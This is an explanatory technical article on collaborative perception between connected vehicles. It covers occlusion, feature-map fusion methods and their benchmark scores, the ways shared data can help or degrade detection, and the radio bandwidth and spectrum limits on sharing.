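# Sharing learned perception features between connected vehicles, and the safety of acting on another vehicle's data

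## Why would a car need another car's sensors?

Connected vehicles exchange data by radio with one another and with roadside equipment. In the simplest case, each vehicle broadcasts its position and speed. Collaborative perception uses the same radio link to combine information from several vehicles' cameras and other sensors, so that one vehicle can react to something only another has in view. Roadside units, which are fixed radio stations that often have their own sensors, can also take part. Researchers also use the terms "cooperative perception" and "collective perception", which mean the same thing for most purposes. The vehicle that receives the data and makes the driving decision is the ego vehicle, and any vehicle or roadside unit that sends it data is a collaborator.

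### From sensors to a driving plan

The data an automated car could send to another depends on what it computes. Many automated cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Cameras pick up colour and text, such as on traffic lights and signs. Radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog.

A neural network called an encoder turns these raw data into a feature map, a grid of numbers that the network computes before it outputs any detected object. A person cannot interpret a single number in the grid, but together the numbers can indicate, for example, that the rear corner of a vehicle is in a certain spot. Many systems use a bird's-eye-view grid, in which each cell represents a patch of ground seen from above. A grid of 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide and holding 64 numbers, would cover a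 square of 100 m by 100 m. For lidar, a common method divides the space above the road into vertical columns, computes one set of numbers per column and arranges the columns in the same top-down layout. Cameras do not measure distance directly, so the network has to estimate depth first, and the resulting grid is less reliable.

A decoder, the later part of the network, then reads the feature map and outputs a list of objects, each with a box giving its position and size, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence value. Further stages track the objects over time, predict where each will move, and choose a path and speed for the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a version of this pipeline that drives paying passengers in US cities with no one at the wheel. In Waymo's system, an encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time, a decoder predicts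 the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the car, and a separate layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

If no sensor has ever had a pedestrian in view, the feature map contains no information about her, so neither the prediction stage nor the checking layer can take her into account.

### Occlusion and stopping distance

One reason a car's sensors miss objects is limited range. Lidar collects fewer points from distant objects, and a distant cyclist covers few camera pixels. Better sensors extend this range. Waymo's sixth-generation vehicle has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with a range of up to 500 m (Waymo, 2024). In February 2026, Waymo announced the start of fully driverless operation with this system.

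The other problem is occlusion, where a solid object blocks the line of sight. A sensor's 500 m range doesn't help it see past a van parked 15 m ahead. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static occlusion, caused by the car's own body, such as the pillar beside the windscreen, from dynamic occlusion, caused by other road users, such as a truck. More sensors on the same car can cover the blind spots created by its own body, but they help much less with the truck because they all look from nearly the same place.

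A calculation shows what occlusion costs. Take a car at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 m/s, with a reaction time $t_r$ of 0.5 s and braking $a$ of 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 6.9\ \text{m} + 16.1\ \text{m} \approx 23\ \text{m}.$$

Now let a pedestrian step out from behind a van and become visible 15 m ahead. The car covers 6.9 m before the brakes act, which leaves 8.1 m for braking, and its speed on reaching her is

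$$\sqrt{13.9^2 - 2 \cdot 6 \cdot 8.1} \approx 9.8\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 35 km/h. Suppose instead that a collaborator on the far side of the van reports the pedestrian one second earlier. The car is then 13.9 m further back, with 28.9 m to go, and stops with nearly 6 m to spare. Those 6 m are worth about 0.4 s at the car's initial speed, so a message that arrives half a second later than this no longer prevents the collision, though it still softens it.

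A car on its own can slow down. With the same reaction time and brakes, a car that can see only 15 m ahead must drive no faster than about 39 km/h to stop in time. Some planning methods build in this caution. As Wang and colleagues describe, the software places a "virtual obstacle" in the hidden area and computes how far it could have moved. But this makes the car slow for every parked van, though almost none of them hide anyone, and the software may still assume the wrong speed for a running child. Another car with a clear view can supply an observation of the hidden area, so the software doesn't have to rely on these assumptions.

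On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) past a queue of stopped vehicles outside a school when a nine-year-old ran out between two of them. The car braked but struck her, and she reported minor injuries, according to preliminary findings from the US transport accident investigator in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and was moving at under 6 mph when it hit her. If that is right, faster detection by the same sensors would have helped little, and the remaining options were a lower speed or a different viewpoint. On the question of speed, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate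 caution so close to a school at drop-off time (*ODI Resume*, 2026). A school surveillance camera filmed the queue from a different viewpoint, and investigators later used the footage. A roadside unit would observe the road from much the same position in real time.

*CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt test scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, in a driving simulator and placed 12 sensor-equipped roadside units around the junction. In one scenario, a pedestrian walks out from behind parked vehicles as the car approaches at 20 to 60 km/h. A collision counted as avoided if the pedestrian was detected in three consecutive frames early enough for braking at 7.72 m/s², after allowing 25 ms for processing and radio delay. Using only its own camera, the car avoided 65.63% of the collisions, and at 55 km/h it detected the pedestrian too late to brake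 in time. The two best-placed roadside units avoided all of them. The car alone avoided about 33% of collisions with a cyclist behind a wall and 100% with a cyclist riding ahead in plain view, where outside help could add nothing. Some roadside cameras were useless throughout because they pointed down the wrong street. The benefit therefore comes from the viewpoint, and the simulation's other assumptions are generous, since 25 ms is a short delay.

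Vehicles can also broadcast their positions without sharing sensor data, and this works well in simulations of collisions between vehicles. Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, simulated crashes from a German accident database and found a large added benefit when radio data about the approaching vehicle triggered partial braking before the car's own sensors could. (V2X, "vehicle-to-everything", covers radio exchange between a vehicle and any other party, including other vehicles (V2V) and roadside infrastructure (V2I).) In *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), such braking at two seconds before the predicted impact avoided every simulated crash at crossings with a blocked view. But most cars have no transmitter, and children don't carry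 one. Boban, Bazzi and colleagues (2026), in *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility*, make this the main argument for collaborative perception, because position broadcasts help only if most road users send them, whereas one equipped vehicle can report all the unequipped road users around it.

### Three places to merge the data

A collaborator can send its data at any of three stages of the pipeline. Early fusion combines raw sensor data, intermediate fusion combines feature maps, and late fusion combines lists of detected objects. In the diagram below, the steps before SEND happen in the collaborator, and the steps after it happen in the ego vehicle, which merges in its own data.

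```
early:         sense → SEND raw data → merge → encode → decode → objects
intermediate:  sense → encode → SEND feature map → merge → decode → objects
late:          sense → encode → decode → SEND object list → merge → objects
```

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) express the same thing in formulas in *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving*. If $X_k$ is the raw data of vehicle $k$, $E$ the encoder, $D$ the decoder and $M$ the merging step, then early fusion computes $D(E(M(X_1,\dots,X_N)))$, intermediate fusion $D(M(E(X_1),\dots,E(X_N)))$, and late fusion $M(D(E(X_1)),\dots,D(E(X_N)))$. The formulas differ only in when $M$ is applied. In practice, $M$ is different software in each case, and for feature maps it is usually a trained network.

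Intermediate fusion became the main research approach because a feature map keeps much of the detail that an object list discards, but needs far less radio capacity than raw data. *SGCP* (2026) puts raw data at over 100 megabits per second for each link. Advances in deep learning also made feature maps practical to compute and merge. *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues) found that 71 of 106 peer-reviewed studies used intermediate fusion, while 15 used late fusion and 6 used early fusion.

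That count stops in March 2024, but *PEARL* (2026) still describes recent work as mainly intermediate. This is a preference among researchers, and it is disputed whether cars on real roads would do better with object lists.

All three kinds of fusion need each vehicle's pose, meaning its position and heading. A collaborator that detects a pedestrian 20 m ahead has located her relative to itself, so the ego vehicle has to use both poses to convert that location into its own coordinates. Pose error is the difference between a reported pose and the true one. If a collaborator's reported heading is wrong by one degree, an object 50 m away from it will appear almost 0.9 m from its true position.

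### How researchers score detection and driving

Testers usually judge whether a detector's reported box is correct by its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true box divided by the area the two boxes cover together. For a car 4 m long and 2 m wide, a box reported 1 m too far forward shares 6 m² with the true box, and together they cover 10 m², so the IoU is 0.6. A box 1 m too far to the side shares 4 m², and together they cover 12 m², so the IoU is 0.33. At a common threshold of 0.5, testers accept the first box and reject the second, although both are off by a metre.

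Average precision (AP) combines many such verdicts into a score from 0 to 1. The tester sorts the reported boxes from most to least confident, then goes down the list and calculates recall (the share of real objects found so far) and precision (the share of reports so far that are correct) at each step. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose there are two real objects and the sorted list runs correct, wrong, correct. Precision is 1 when the first object is found and 2/3 when the second is found, so AP is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or about 0.83.

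AP is convenient, and nearly every study of collaborative perception reports it, but it is poorly suited to this purpose. A missed car counts the same whether it is parked 60 m behind the ego vehicle or turning across its path, so Wang and colleagues object that AP has no direct link to collision risk. A method can also raise its AP by drawing tighter boxes around cars that the ego vehicle had already found. Wan and colleagues note that the field adopted AP from single-car research, and that a measure designed for sharing, recall on objects that a vehicle could not detect alone, is rarely used.

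In an open-loop test, researchers feed a driving system a recording and compare its plan with, for example, the path that a human driver took. The system's output has no effect on what happens next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens this to stepping into a video replay, in which the surrounding traffic moves but ignores the car. In a closed-loop test, the system drives in a simulator and its actions affect what happens next, so an early mistake can put it in a situation that no recording contains. Simulators often grade such runs with a driving score from 0 to 100, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The avoidance rates in *CarlaNCAP* belong with the open-loop results, because the simulated car never braked and researchers calculated from recorded frames whether it could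 have stopped.

In the scenario with the hidden pedestrian, the car detected her in 13.97% of the frames, while at least one roadside unit detected her in 98.93%. So in at least 84% of the frames, a roadside unit correctly reported a pedestrian the car had not detected. The car could not have distinguished those reports from a false report of a pedestrian behind the parked vehicles. It also cannot safely wait for confirmation. In the example at 50 km/h, a car that waits until its own sensors detect the pedestrian hits her at 35 km/h. Shared data are most useful when the car cannot check them, which leaves open when it should act on them.

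## How are one car's features merged into another's?

In intermediate fusion, the ego vehicle blends the sender's feature map into its own. It never receives a message such as "pedestrian behind the van" that its software could accept or reject. Most methods follow the same steps and differ mainly in how they compute the blend.

### One frame, from sensor to boxes

Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian from the ego vehicle, but an oncoming car can see her clearly. Both cars scan the street with lidar and encode the points into a bird's-eye-view grid. *V2X-ViT* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) starts with a grid of 0.4 m squares that extends 140 m ahead of and behind the ego vehicle and 40 m to either side, for a total of 700 by 200 squares.

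The oncoming car then compresses its map, because a grid of 200 by 200 cells with 64 numbers per cell holds 2.56 million numbers, or about 10 MB per frame at four bytes each. Compression is commonly done with a 1×1 convolution, a small network layer that combines the numbers within each cell into fewer numbers. The default setting in V2X-ViT shrinks the map 32-fold, which would leave two numbers per cell here. A matching layer in the ego vehicle then expands them back to 64, with some loss. The message also carries the sender's pose and the time of the measurement.

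The ego vehicle now has a map centred on another car that faces the other way, so it has to warp the map into its own coordinates. Let $t_e$ and $\theta_e$ be the ego vehicle's position and heading on a shared map, and $t_s$ and $\theta_s$ those of the sender. If the sender locates something at $p_s$ relative to itself, its place relative to the ego vehicle is

$$p_e = R(\theta_s-\theta_e)\,p_s + R(-\theta_e)\,(t_s-t_e), \qquad R(\theta)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

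Suppose the ego vehicle is at the origin, facing along the first axis, and the oncoming car is at (40.2, 4), facing the opposite way. A pedestrian is 25 m ahead of the oncoming car and 7 m to its left, so her position in that car's frame is $p_s = (25, 7)$. Converting to the ego vehicle's frame takes a half-turn, which flips both signs, and then adds the oncoming car's position, so $p_e = (-25, -7) + (40.2, 4) = (15.2, -3)$. She is 15.2 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 3 m to its right.

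In practice the software runs the formula backwards. For each cell of the ego grid, it calculates which point of the sender's grid covers the same ground, which is seldom the centre of a cell. With half-metre cells, the ego cell centred at (15.25, −2.75) corresponds to the point (24.95, 6.75) in the sender's grid, which lies 0.2 m past one cell centre and 0.3 m short of the next. The software therefore adds 60% of the nearer cell's numbers to 40% of the other's, a procedure called bilinear interpolation. It also marks the cells that the sender's grid doesn't reach, so that the next step ignores them. The warp accounts for the positions of the two cars, but not for the pedestrian's movement while the message is on its way.

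After the warp, each cell of the ego grid has two sets of numbers for the same patch of ground, and a fusion rule merges them into one. The decoder then turns the merged grid into boxes, much as it would with the car's own grid. When several boxes overlap, the software usually keeps the most confident one, a step called non-maximum suppression.

*OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) moved the coordinate change to the sender. The ego vehicle first broadcasts its pose, and each collaborator converts its raw lidar points into the ego vehicle's coordinates before encoding them. V2X-ViT does the same, then warps the received feature map only to account for how far the ego vehicle has moved since its broadcast. When Xu and colleagues had the V2X-ViT collaborators encode in their own coordinates instead, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 fell from 0.712 to 0.623. They attribute the loss to each sender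 cropping its points to the area around itself, which kept some points that were of no use to the ego vehicle.

A collaborator that encodes its data in each receiver's coordinates would have to encode it five times and send five different messages to reach five receivers, whereas with its own coordinates it could encode once and broadcast. The V2X-ViT paper acknowledges that its approach scales poorly. Many of the best published scores, including those for OPV2V, V2X-ViT and the road recordings in V2V4Real described below, depend on encoding in the receiver's coordinates.

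### Rules for merging one cell

A small example shows how the fusion rules differ. Each cell has two numbers instead of 64. The first is high when the cell contains an object, and the second is high when the ground is empty, though real channels don't have such clear meanings. The ego vehicle has no lidar points behind the van, so its encoder outputs (0.2, 0.6) for the pedestrian's cell. The oncoming car's encoder outputs (1.0, 0.2).

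The oldest of the rules takes the larger value in each channel. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *F-Cooper*, applied it to the 128 numbers that their encoder computes for each occupied cell:

$$h^{\,i} = \max\left(h_e^{\,i},\, h_s^{\,i}\right), \qquad i = 1,\dots,128.$$

In the example, the result is (1.0, 0.6). The rule needs no training and works for any number of senders. However, it can't give less weight to a poor sender, and it keeps the ego vehicle's mistaken "empty" value beside the sender's "object" value, so the decoder has to resolve the conflict.

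Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues (2020), in *V2VNet*, replaced the maximum with a graph neural network. The ego vehicle's computer represents each car, including itself, as a node holding a feature map, and updates the nodes over several rounds. In each round, a small network $\mathrm{CNN}$ compares the warped map of a sender with the map of the receiver and computes a message. A mask $M$ removes areas that the two maps do not both cover. The receiver averages the messages and updates its own map:

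$$m_{s\to e} = M\cdot \mathrm{CNN}\left(h_s, h_e\right), \qquad h_e \leftarrow (1-z)\,h_e + z\,\tilde h .$$

Here $\tilde h$ is a candidate map computed from the averaged messages and the receiver's current map, and $z$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each number. If the candidate equals the sender's values and the gate is 0.75, one round changes the receiver's values from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.3). Unlike taking the maximum, this update can lower a number as well as raise it.

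Attention does a similar job in one step. In AttFuse, the method introduced with *OPV2V*, the network takes all the feature vectors for one patch of ground and computes a weighted average. In the simplest form of attention, the weights come from the similarity between the ego vehicle's vector and each of the others:

$$h = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(h_e\cdot h_j/\sqrt{C})}{\sum_k \exp(h_e\cdot h_k/\sqrt{C})},$$

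where $C$ is the number of channels and the sums include the ego vehicle itself. This formula, called softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. In the example, the ego vehicle's similarity to itself is 0.40 and to the sender 0.32, which gives weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and a merged cell of (0.59, 0.41). Similarity alone is an odd basis for fusion, since a sender is most useful where it disagrees with the ego vehicle. Training has to shape the encoder so that strong evidence of an object still attracts weight.

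In *Learning Distilled Collaboration Graph for Multi-Agent Perception*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained a separate small network to set the weights. Their method, DiscoNet, joins the ego vehicle's and the sender's vectors for a cell, reduces them to a single score, and applies softmax to all the vehicles' scores to get the weights. If the ego vehicle scores 0.5 and the sender 1.9, the sender gets a weight of 0.8 and the merged cell is (0.84, 0.28).

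The training method, called distillation, was also new to this problem. Li and colleagues first trained a "teacher" network on the combined raw lidar points of all vehicles, which would be too much data to send on the road. They then trained the feature-sharing "student", the only network the cars need, both to find objects and to make its merged map resemble the teacher's in every cell.

V2X-ViT added the distinction between cars and roadside units. A roadside lidar stands higher, often has a better view and may be a different model, so its numbers can mean something slightly different. The network therefore learns separate parameters for each type of sender and a separate matrix $W$ for each pairing of types, such as a roadside unit sending to a vehicle. With $K$ and $Q$ as learned projections of the two vectors, the score is

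$$\text{score}(e,s) = \frac{K(h_s)\,W_{\text{type}}\,Q(h_e)^{T}}{\sqrt{C}}.$$

Suppose a roadside unit replaces the oncoming car and outputs the same numbers, and the learned matrix only multiplies the unit's "object" value by the ego vehicle's "empty" value and then by 5. The unit's score is 5 × 1.0 × 0.6 / √2 = 2.12, against 0.28 for the ego vehicle's own vector if that is scored as in AttFuse. The unit gets a weight of 0.86, and the merged cell is (0.89, 0.25). Such a matrix can give a vector more weight because it disagrees with the ego vehicle's, which plain similarity can't do. V2X-ViT then applies attention among neighbouring cells, in windows 4, 8 and 16 cells wide, so that an object a few cells from its true place can still be matched.

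The table shows the merged cell from each example next to the measured AP at IoU 0.7. V2XSet is a simulated data set, and the results in its "noisy" column were measured with added pose errors and a 100 ms delay.

| Rule | Example cell | V2XSet, perfect data | V2XSet, noisy data | V2V4Real, road data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | (0.20, 0.60) | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.220 |
| F-Cooper (2019) | (1.00, 0.60) | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.318 |
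| V2VNet (2020) | (0.80, 0.30) | 0.677 | 0.493 | 0.343 |
| AttFuse (2021) | (0.59, 0.41) | 0.664 | 0.487 | 0.336 |
| DiscoNet (2021) | (0.84, 0.28) | 0.695 | 0.541 | not tested |
| V2X-ViT (2022) | (0.89, 0.25) | 0.712 | 0.614 | 0.369 |

With perfect data, the choice of rule changes the score by at most 0.05, while sharing features at all raises it by at least 0.26. The plain maximum ranks third of the five rules. The differences are larger with noisy data, where V2X-ViT scores 0.145 higher than the maximum. The V2X-ViT team also built V2XSet, which may favor their method, but V2X-ViT also leads on the road recordings, by a smaller margin.

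Older merging methods are still used in recent work. *UrbanIng-V2X*, a road data set published in October 2025, uses F-Cooper, AttFuse and V2X-ViT as reference methods, along with Where2comm and CoBEVT, both from 2022. Where2comm sends only the cells where the sender's network detects something with high confidence. CoBEVT applies attention both to nearby cells and to a sparse selection of distant ones. *SimBEV2X* (2026) combines a network that merges features by taking their maximum with CoBEVT-style attention, and reports better results than with the maximum alone.

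Researchers have changed the fusion rule itself less than the parts around it. Song, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Wireless Communication as an Information Sensor for Multi-agent Cooperative Perception* that simple symmetric rules such as the maximum break down when vehicles carry different sensors, because they can't adjust for differences in the data. Newer methods use earlier frames as well as the current one. Yazgan, Graf and colleagues (2024) describe several from 2023, such as SCOPE and How2comm, in *A Survey on Intermediate Fusion Methods for Collaborative Perception*. Song and colleagues point to TraF-Align, which learns the paths features move along and gathers past features from those paths. *ViCo3D* (2026) uses Meta's DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, in lidar-based sharing, but its tests still rely on V2XSet and another data set from 2022.

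### How much sharing improves detection

The largest gains come from simulation, where researchers can equip as many cars as they like. Wang and colleagues built V2V-Sim for their V2VNet tests by recreating recorded traffic in a lidar simulator. OPV2V and V2XSet come from CARLA, an open driving simulator. For V2V4Real, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2023) drove two sensor-equipped cars together for 410 km through Columbus, Ohio, and on nearby highways, then labelled 240,000 boxes by hand. The next table gives AP at IoU 0.7 with no sharing and with each of the three kinds of fusion. For feature sharing, it uses the best method in each study.

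| Data set | Origin | Lidar frames | No sharing | Object lists | Raw data | Feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V-Sim | simulated | 51,200 | 0.685 | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.899 |
| OPV2V | simulated | 11,464 | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.800 | 0.815 |
| V2XSet | simulated | 11,447 | 0.402 | 0.620 | 0.710 | 0.712 |
| V2V4Real | road | 20,000 | 0.220 | 0.267 | 0.321 | 0.369 |

Feature maps add 0.21 to 0.31 in simulation and 0.15 on the road. The OPV2V row is for one detector, PointPillars. With three other detectors on the same frames, Xu and colleagues measured gains of 0.22 to 0.34, so the gain depends on the single-car system as well as the traffic.

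Roadside sensors also improve detection on real streets. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2022) recorded 39,000 lidar frames at 28 intersections in Beijing for *DAIR-V2X*, pairing a car's 40-beam lidar with a 300-beam roadside lidar. On 9,331 closely synchronised pairs of frames, merging raw data or object lists scored 0.10 to 0.20 higher than detection from one viewpoint. Scores from different papers on this data set are hard to compare because the original labels cover only the camera's field of view, while later studies, including *DI-V2X* (2023), use labels for the full 360 degrees.

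Newer datasets recorded on real roads are larger or more varied. V2X-Real (2024), recorded with two cars and roadside sensors at a single intersection, contains 33,000 lidar frames and more than 1.2 million bounding boxes (Guo et al., 2025, *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*). Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues (2025) also used two cars for UrbanIng-V2X, recording 34 scenes of 20 seconds at three intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, and labelling about 712,000 boxes. They warn that a network trained and tested on similar intersections can score misleadingly well. The largest simulated dataset, SimBEV2X, has up to eight connected vehicles and four roadside units in a scene.

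#### Why the gains differ

Part of the difference comes from which objects are scored. The OPV2V and V2XSet evaluations include every vehicle hit by at least one lidar point from any connected vehicle, and Yu and colleagues likewise combine the labels from both viewpoints. The car on its own therefore loses marks for objects it could not have detected. This is a fair way to measure what sharing adds, but the gain then depends on how many such objects the recording contains. In the V2VNet tests, sharing raised AP by more than 0.60 for objects hit by six or fewer lidar points.

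Sharing also helps more with distant vehicles. In V2V4Real, the car alone reached an AP of only 0.048 at IoU 0.5 for vehicles 50 to 100 m away, while the best sharing method reached 0.491. Within 30 m, where the car already did well, sharing raised AP from 0.692 to 0.823. The overall gain is therefore large in a test area with many distant or hidden vehicles, even if sharing helps little close to the car.

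Detection accuracy also depends on the number and position of the collaborators. V2V4Real always has two cars, while OPV2V has about three on average and up to seven. At a busy simulated intersection, Xu and colleagues found that AP kept rising as they added connected cars, but more slowly after the fourth. By then, cars on different sides of the intersection covered most of the blind spots. Most data sets have fewer than five viewpoints per frame, as Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving*, so they provide little evidence about dense traffic in which dozens of cars transmit.

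Simulators also supply exact poses and simultaneous measurements. On the road, two lidars scan the same moving car at different moments. Even with carefully synchronised clocks, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues estimate that the position of a vehicle moving at 50 km/h can differ by up to 0.7 m between two scans. For a car 4 m long and 2 m wide, a shift of 0.7 m along its length lowers the IoU to 0.70, the lowest value the stricter test accepts.

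However, misalignment can't explain all of the gap between simulation and road. In V2V4Real, when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.7, AP fell from 0.398 to 0.220 for a car on its own and from 0.649 to 0.369 with V2X-ViT. Both lost a little over 40% of their score, while a car on its own lost only 11% in OPV2V. So precise boxes were harder to produce on the road data even without sharing. Possible reasons include lidars with 32 beams instead of 64 and hand-drawn labels.

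Feature-sharing networks trained in simulation do poorly on road data. Xu and colleagues trained five methods on the simulated dataset OPV2V and tested them on the road dataset V2V4Real, where they scored between 0.225 and 0.326 at IoU 0.5. The same methods scored between 0.607 and 0.665 after training on road data, and a single-car network trained on road data scored 0.398. Adapting the simulation-trained networks with unlabelled road recordings raised their scores, but only the best one, at 0.402, then beat the single-car network.

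### How a sender affects objects the ego vehicle has already detected

The averages above include objects that the ego vehicle can detect alone, and fusion changes the features for those objects too. Suppose a car is in plain view ahead, and the ego vehicle's encoder outputs (0.9, 0.1) for its cell. A collaborator with a blocked view outputs (0.1, 0.9) for the same cell, as if the road were empty. If the fusion network gives the collaborator a weight of 0.8, the merged cell is (0.26, 0.74), and the decoder may no longer output a box. The maximum rule gives (0.9, 0.9), a combination that neither encoder produced.

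Training normally teaches the network to give the sender a low weight in such a cell. But the weights add up to 1, so any weight for the sender reduces the ego vehicle's share. The sender's own values also partly determine its weight. In DiscoNet, for instance, the score for a cell depends on both cars' vectors. The usual training data contain no false messages for the network to learn from.

Changing a value in one cell can move or remove a box some distance away, because V2X-ViT's attention windows span up to 16 cells and a decoder commonly combines neighbouring cells. Xu and colleagues plotted V2X-ViT's attention weights and found that the ego vehicle generally gave more weight to the roadside unit than to the other car, most clearly in hidden areas. That is sensible when the roadside unit has the better view, but it means that one sender can dominate the merged map.

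Merging another vehicle's data can make detection worse close to the car, even when nobody has tampered with it. In V2V4Real, the car alone had an average precision of 0.426 within 30 m, at IoU 0.7. Merging object lists lowered this to 0.368. AttFuse raised it to 0.441 when the data arrived without delay, but with a 100 ms delay it scored 0.414, worse than the car alone. V2X-ViT still scored 0.504 with the same delay. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019 with the version of F-Cooper that merges bird's-eye-view maps. On multi-lane roads, precision rose from 22% to 57% for cars beyond 20 m but fell from 63% to 50% for nearer cars. Some of that loss may have come from simulating two vehicles with recordings of one vehicle at different times, which misplaces moving traffic. But precision for near objects also fell at road intersections, from 78% to 74%, where they used two real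 cars.

Sharing object lists can cause the same problem. In non-maximum suppression, a collaborator's confident but misplaced box can replace the ego vehicle's accurate one. However, the ego vehicle still has its own list and can compare it with the merged one. With feature fusion, it can make that comparison only if it also runs its decoder on its own unmerged features. AP also masks these losses, because a method that finds ten hidden cars but loses one that the ego vehicle had detected alone will usually score higher than no sharing.

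## How much can be sent over the radio link?

The fusion rules above all assume that the collaborator's feature map has reached the ego vehicle. At full size it won't get there in time. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V2X-DSC*, take as typical a map of 256 by 256 cells with 64 numbers per cell, each stored in 32 bits. Its size is

$$64 \times 256 \times 256 \times 4\ \text{bytes} \approx 16.8\ \text{MB},$$

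so at ten frames a second one car produces 1.3 Gbit/s. Zeng and colleagues put the capacity of Wi-Fi-based vehicle radio at about 10 Mbit/s, which all the cars in range have to share. A single frame would occupy that channel for 13 seconds.

### The budget for one frame

Suppose 20 cars divide 10 Mbit/s equally. Each gets 0.5 Mbit/s, which at ten frames a second is 50,000 bits, or about 6 kB, per frame. The map then has to shrink by a factor of about 2,700. For a map of $S$ bits, $f$ frames a second, $N$ transmitting cars and a shared rate $R$, the factor is

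$$k = \frac{S f N}{R}.$$

The answer moves a long way with the assumptions, as the table shows for the same 16.8 MB map at ten frames a second.

| Shared rate | Cars transmitting | Budget per car and frame | Compression needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Mbit/s | 5 | 125 kB | 130 times |
| 50 Mbit/s | 20 | 31 kB | 540 times |
| 10 Mbit/s | 5 | 25 kB | 670 times |
| 10 Mbit/s | 20 | 6 kB | 2,700 times |
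| 5 Mbit/s | 50 | 1.25 kB | 13,000 times |

Storing each number in 16 bits halves the compression factor needed. Sending five frames a second also halves it, but makes the data older. A smaller grid needs less compression too. The 200 by 200 grid from the first section needs a factor of about 1,600 in the 20-car case. V2X-ViT's default 32-fold compression would reduce that grid to 320 kB, and one car sending it ten times a second would need 26 Mbit/s.

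### What the radios can carry

One family of vehicle radios is based on Wi-Fi. US regulators call it dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). The IEEE 802.11p standard offers nominal rates of 3 to 27 Mbit/s in a 10 MHz channel, and systems commonly use 6 Mbit/s because the slower settings have a longer range. Its successor, 802.11bd, adds stronger error correction and can use a 20 MHz channel.

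The other family, C-V2X, comes from mobile telephony. Its sidelink, which has an LTE version and a newer 5G version, lets vehicles transmit to each other without a base station. C-V2X vehicles can also use the ordinary mobile network, which has more capacity but depends on coverage and sends data on a longer path through the operator's equipment.

Zeng and colleagues put the sidelink's capacity at 50 to 100 Mbit/s, shared among neighbours, but cite no measurement for it. A rough calculation suggests this is optimistic for cars at a junction. A 20 MHz channel carries at most about 20 million radio symbols a second, and a robust setting puts one data bit on each symbol. Reference signals and guard intervals reduce the resulting data rate. In a 10 MHz channel, for example, 802.11p achieves 6 Mbit/s rather than the 10 Mbit/s this calculation gives. At that efficiency, a 20 MHz channel yields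 about 12 Mbit/s, or 24 Mbit/s with two data bits per symbol. A rate of 50 to 100 Mbit/s needs at least 2.5 to 5 data bits per symbol, which suits a nearby receiver with a clean signal better than a broadcast meant for a car on the far side of the crossing.

Congestion lowers the usable rate further. Away from a base station, each car decides for itself when to transmit. A Wi-Fi-based radio listens and waits until the channel is quiet. An LTE sidelink radio observes which slots other cars have used and reserves a free one for its next several messages. Two cars that can't hear each other may still transmit at the same moment, and a car between them may then receive neither message. Collisions become more frequent as the channel fills, so the standards require vehicles to measure how busy it is and transmit less when it is crowded. If half of a 12 Mbit/s channel is usable, 20 cars have less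 than 4 kB each per frame, and the compression factor rises to about 4,500. The position broadcasts described in the first section also need part of that capacity.

The channel load also depends on whether each message is meant for one receiver or many. If each of 20 cars broadcasts once per frame, the channel carries 20 messages. If each car prepares a separate message for each of the other 19, it carries 380, and the budget per message in a 10 Mbit/s channel falls from 6 kB to about 330 bytes. Tailored messages save capacity only if each is less than a nineteenth of the size of a common one. The LTE sidelink can only broadcast, so the sender gets no acknowledgement from the radio layer. The 5G sidelink can also address one car or a group and ask for confirmation.

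3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, has set targets for sensor sharing in its specification TS 22.186. At a lower degree of automation, a car should be able to send 1,600 bytes ten times a second, with each message arriving within 100 ms. At a higher degree, the targets run from 10 Mbit/s within 50 ms over a range of 1,000 m to 1 Gbit/s within 10 ms over 50 m. A rate of 1 Gbit/s would be nearly enough for an uncompressed feature map. But these are design requirements, and the most demanding ones need far more spectrum than cars have at 5.9 GHz.

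#### Spectrum in the United States

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, reserved 75 MHz around 5.9 GHz for vehicle communication. According to the FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), DSRC services had still not come to fruition 20 years later. In 2020 the FCC therefore opened the lower 45 MHz to unlicensed devices such as Wi-Fi routers. It kept the upper 30 MHz, from 5.895 to 5.925 GHz, for vehicles and chose C-V2X as the only technology allowed there.

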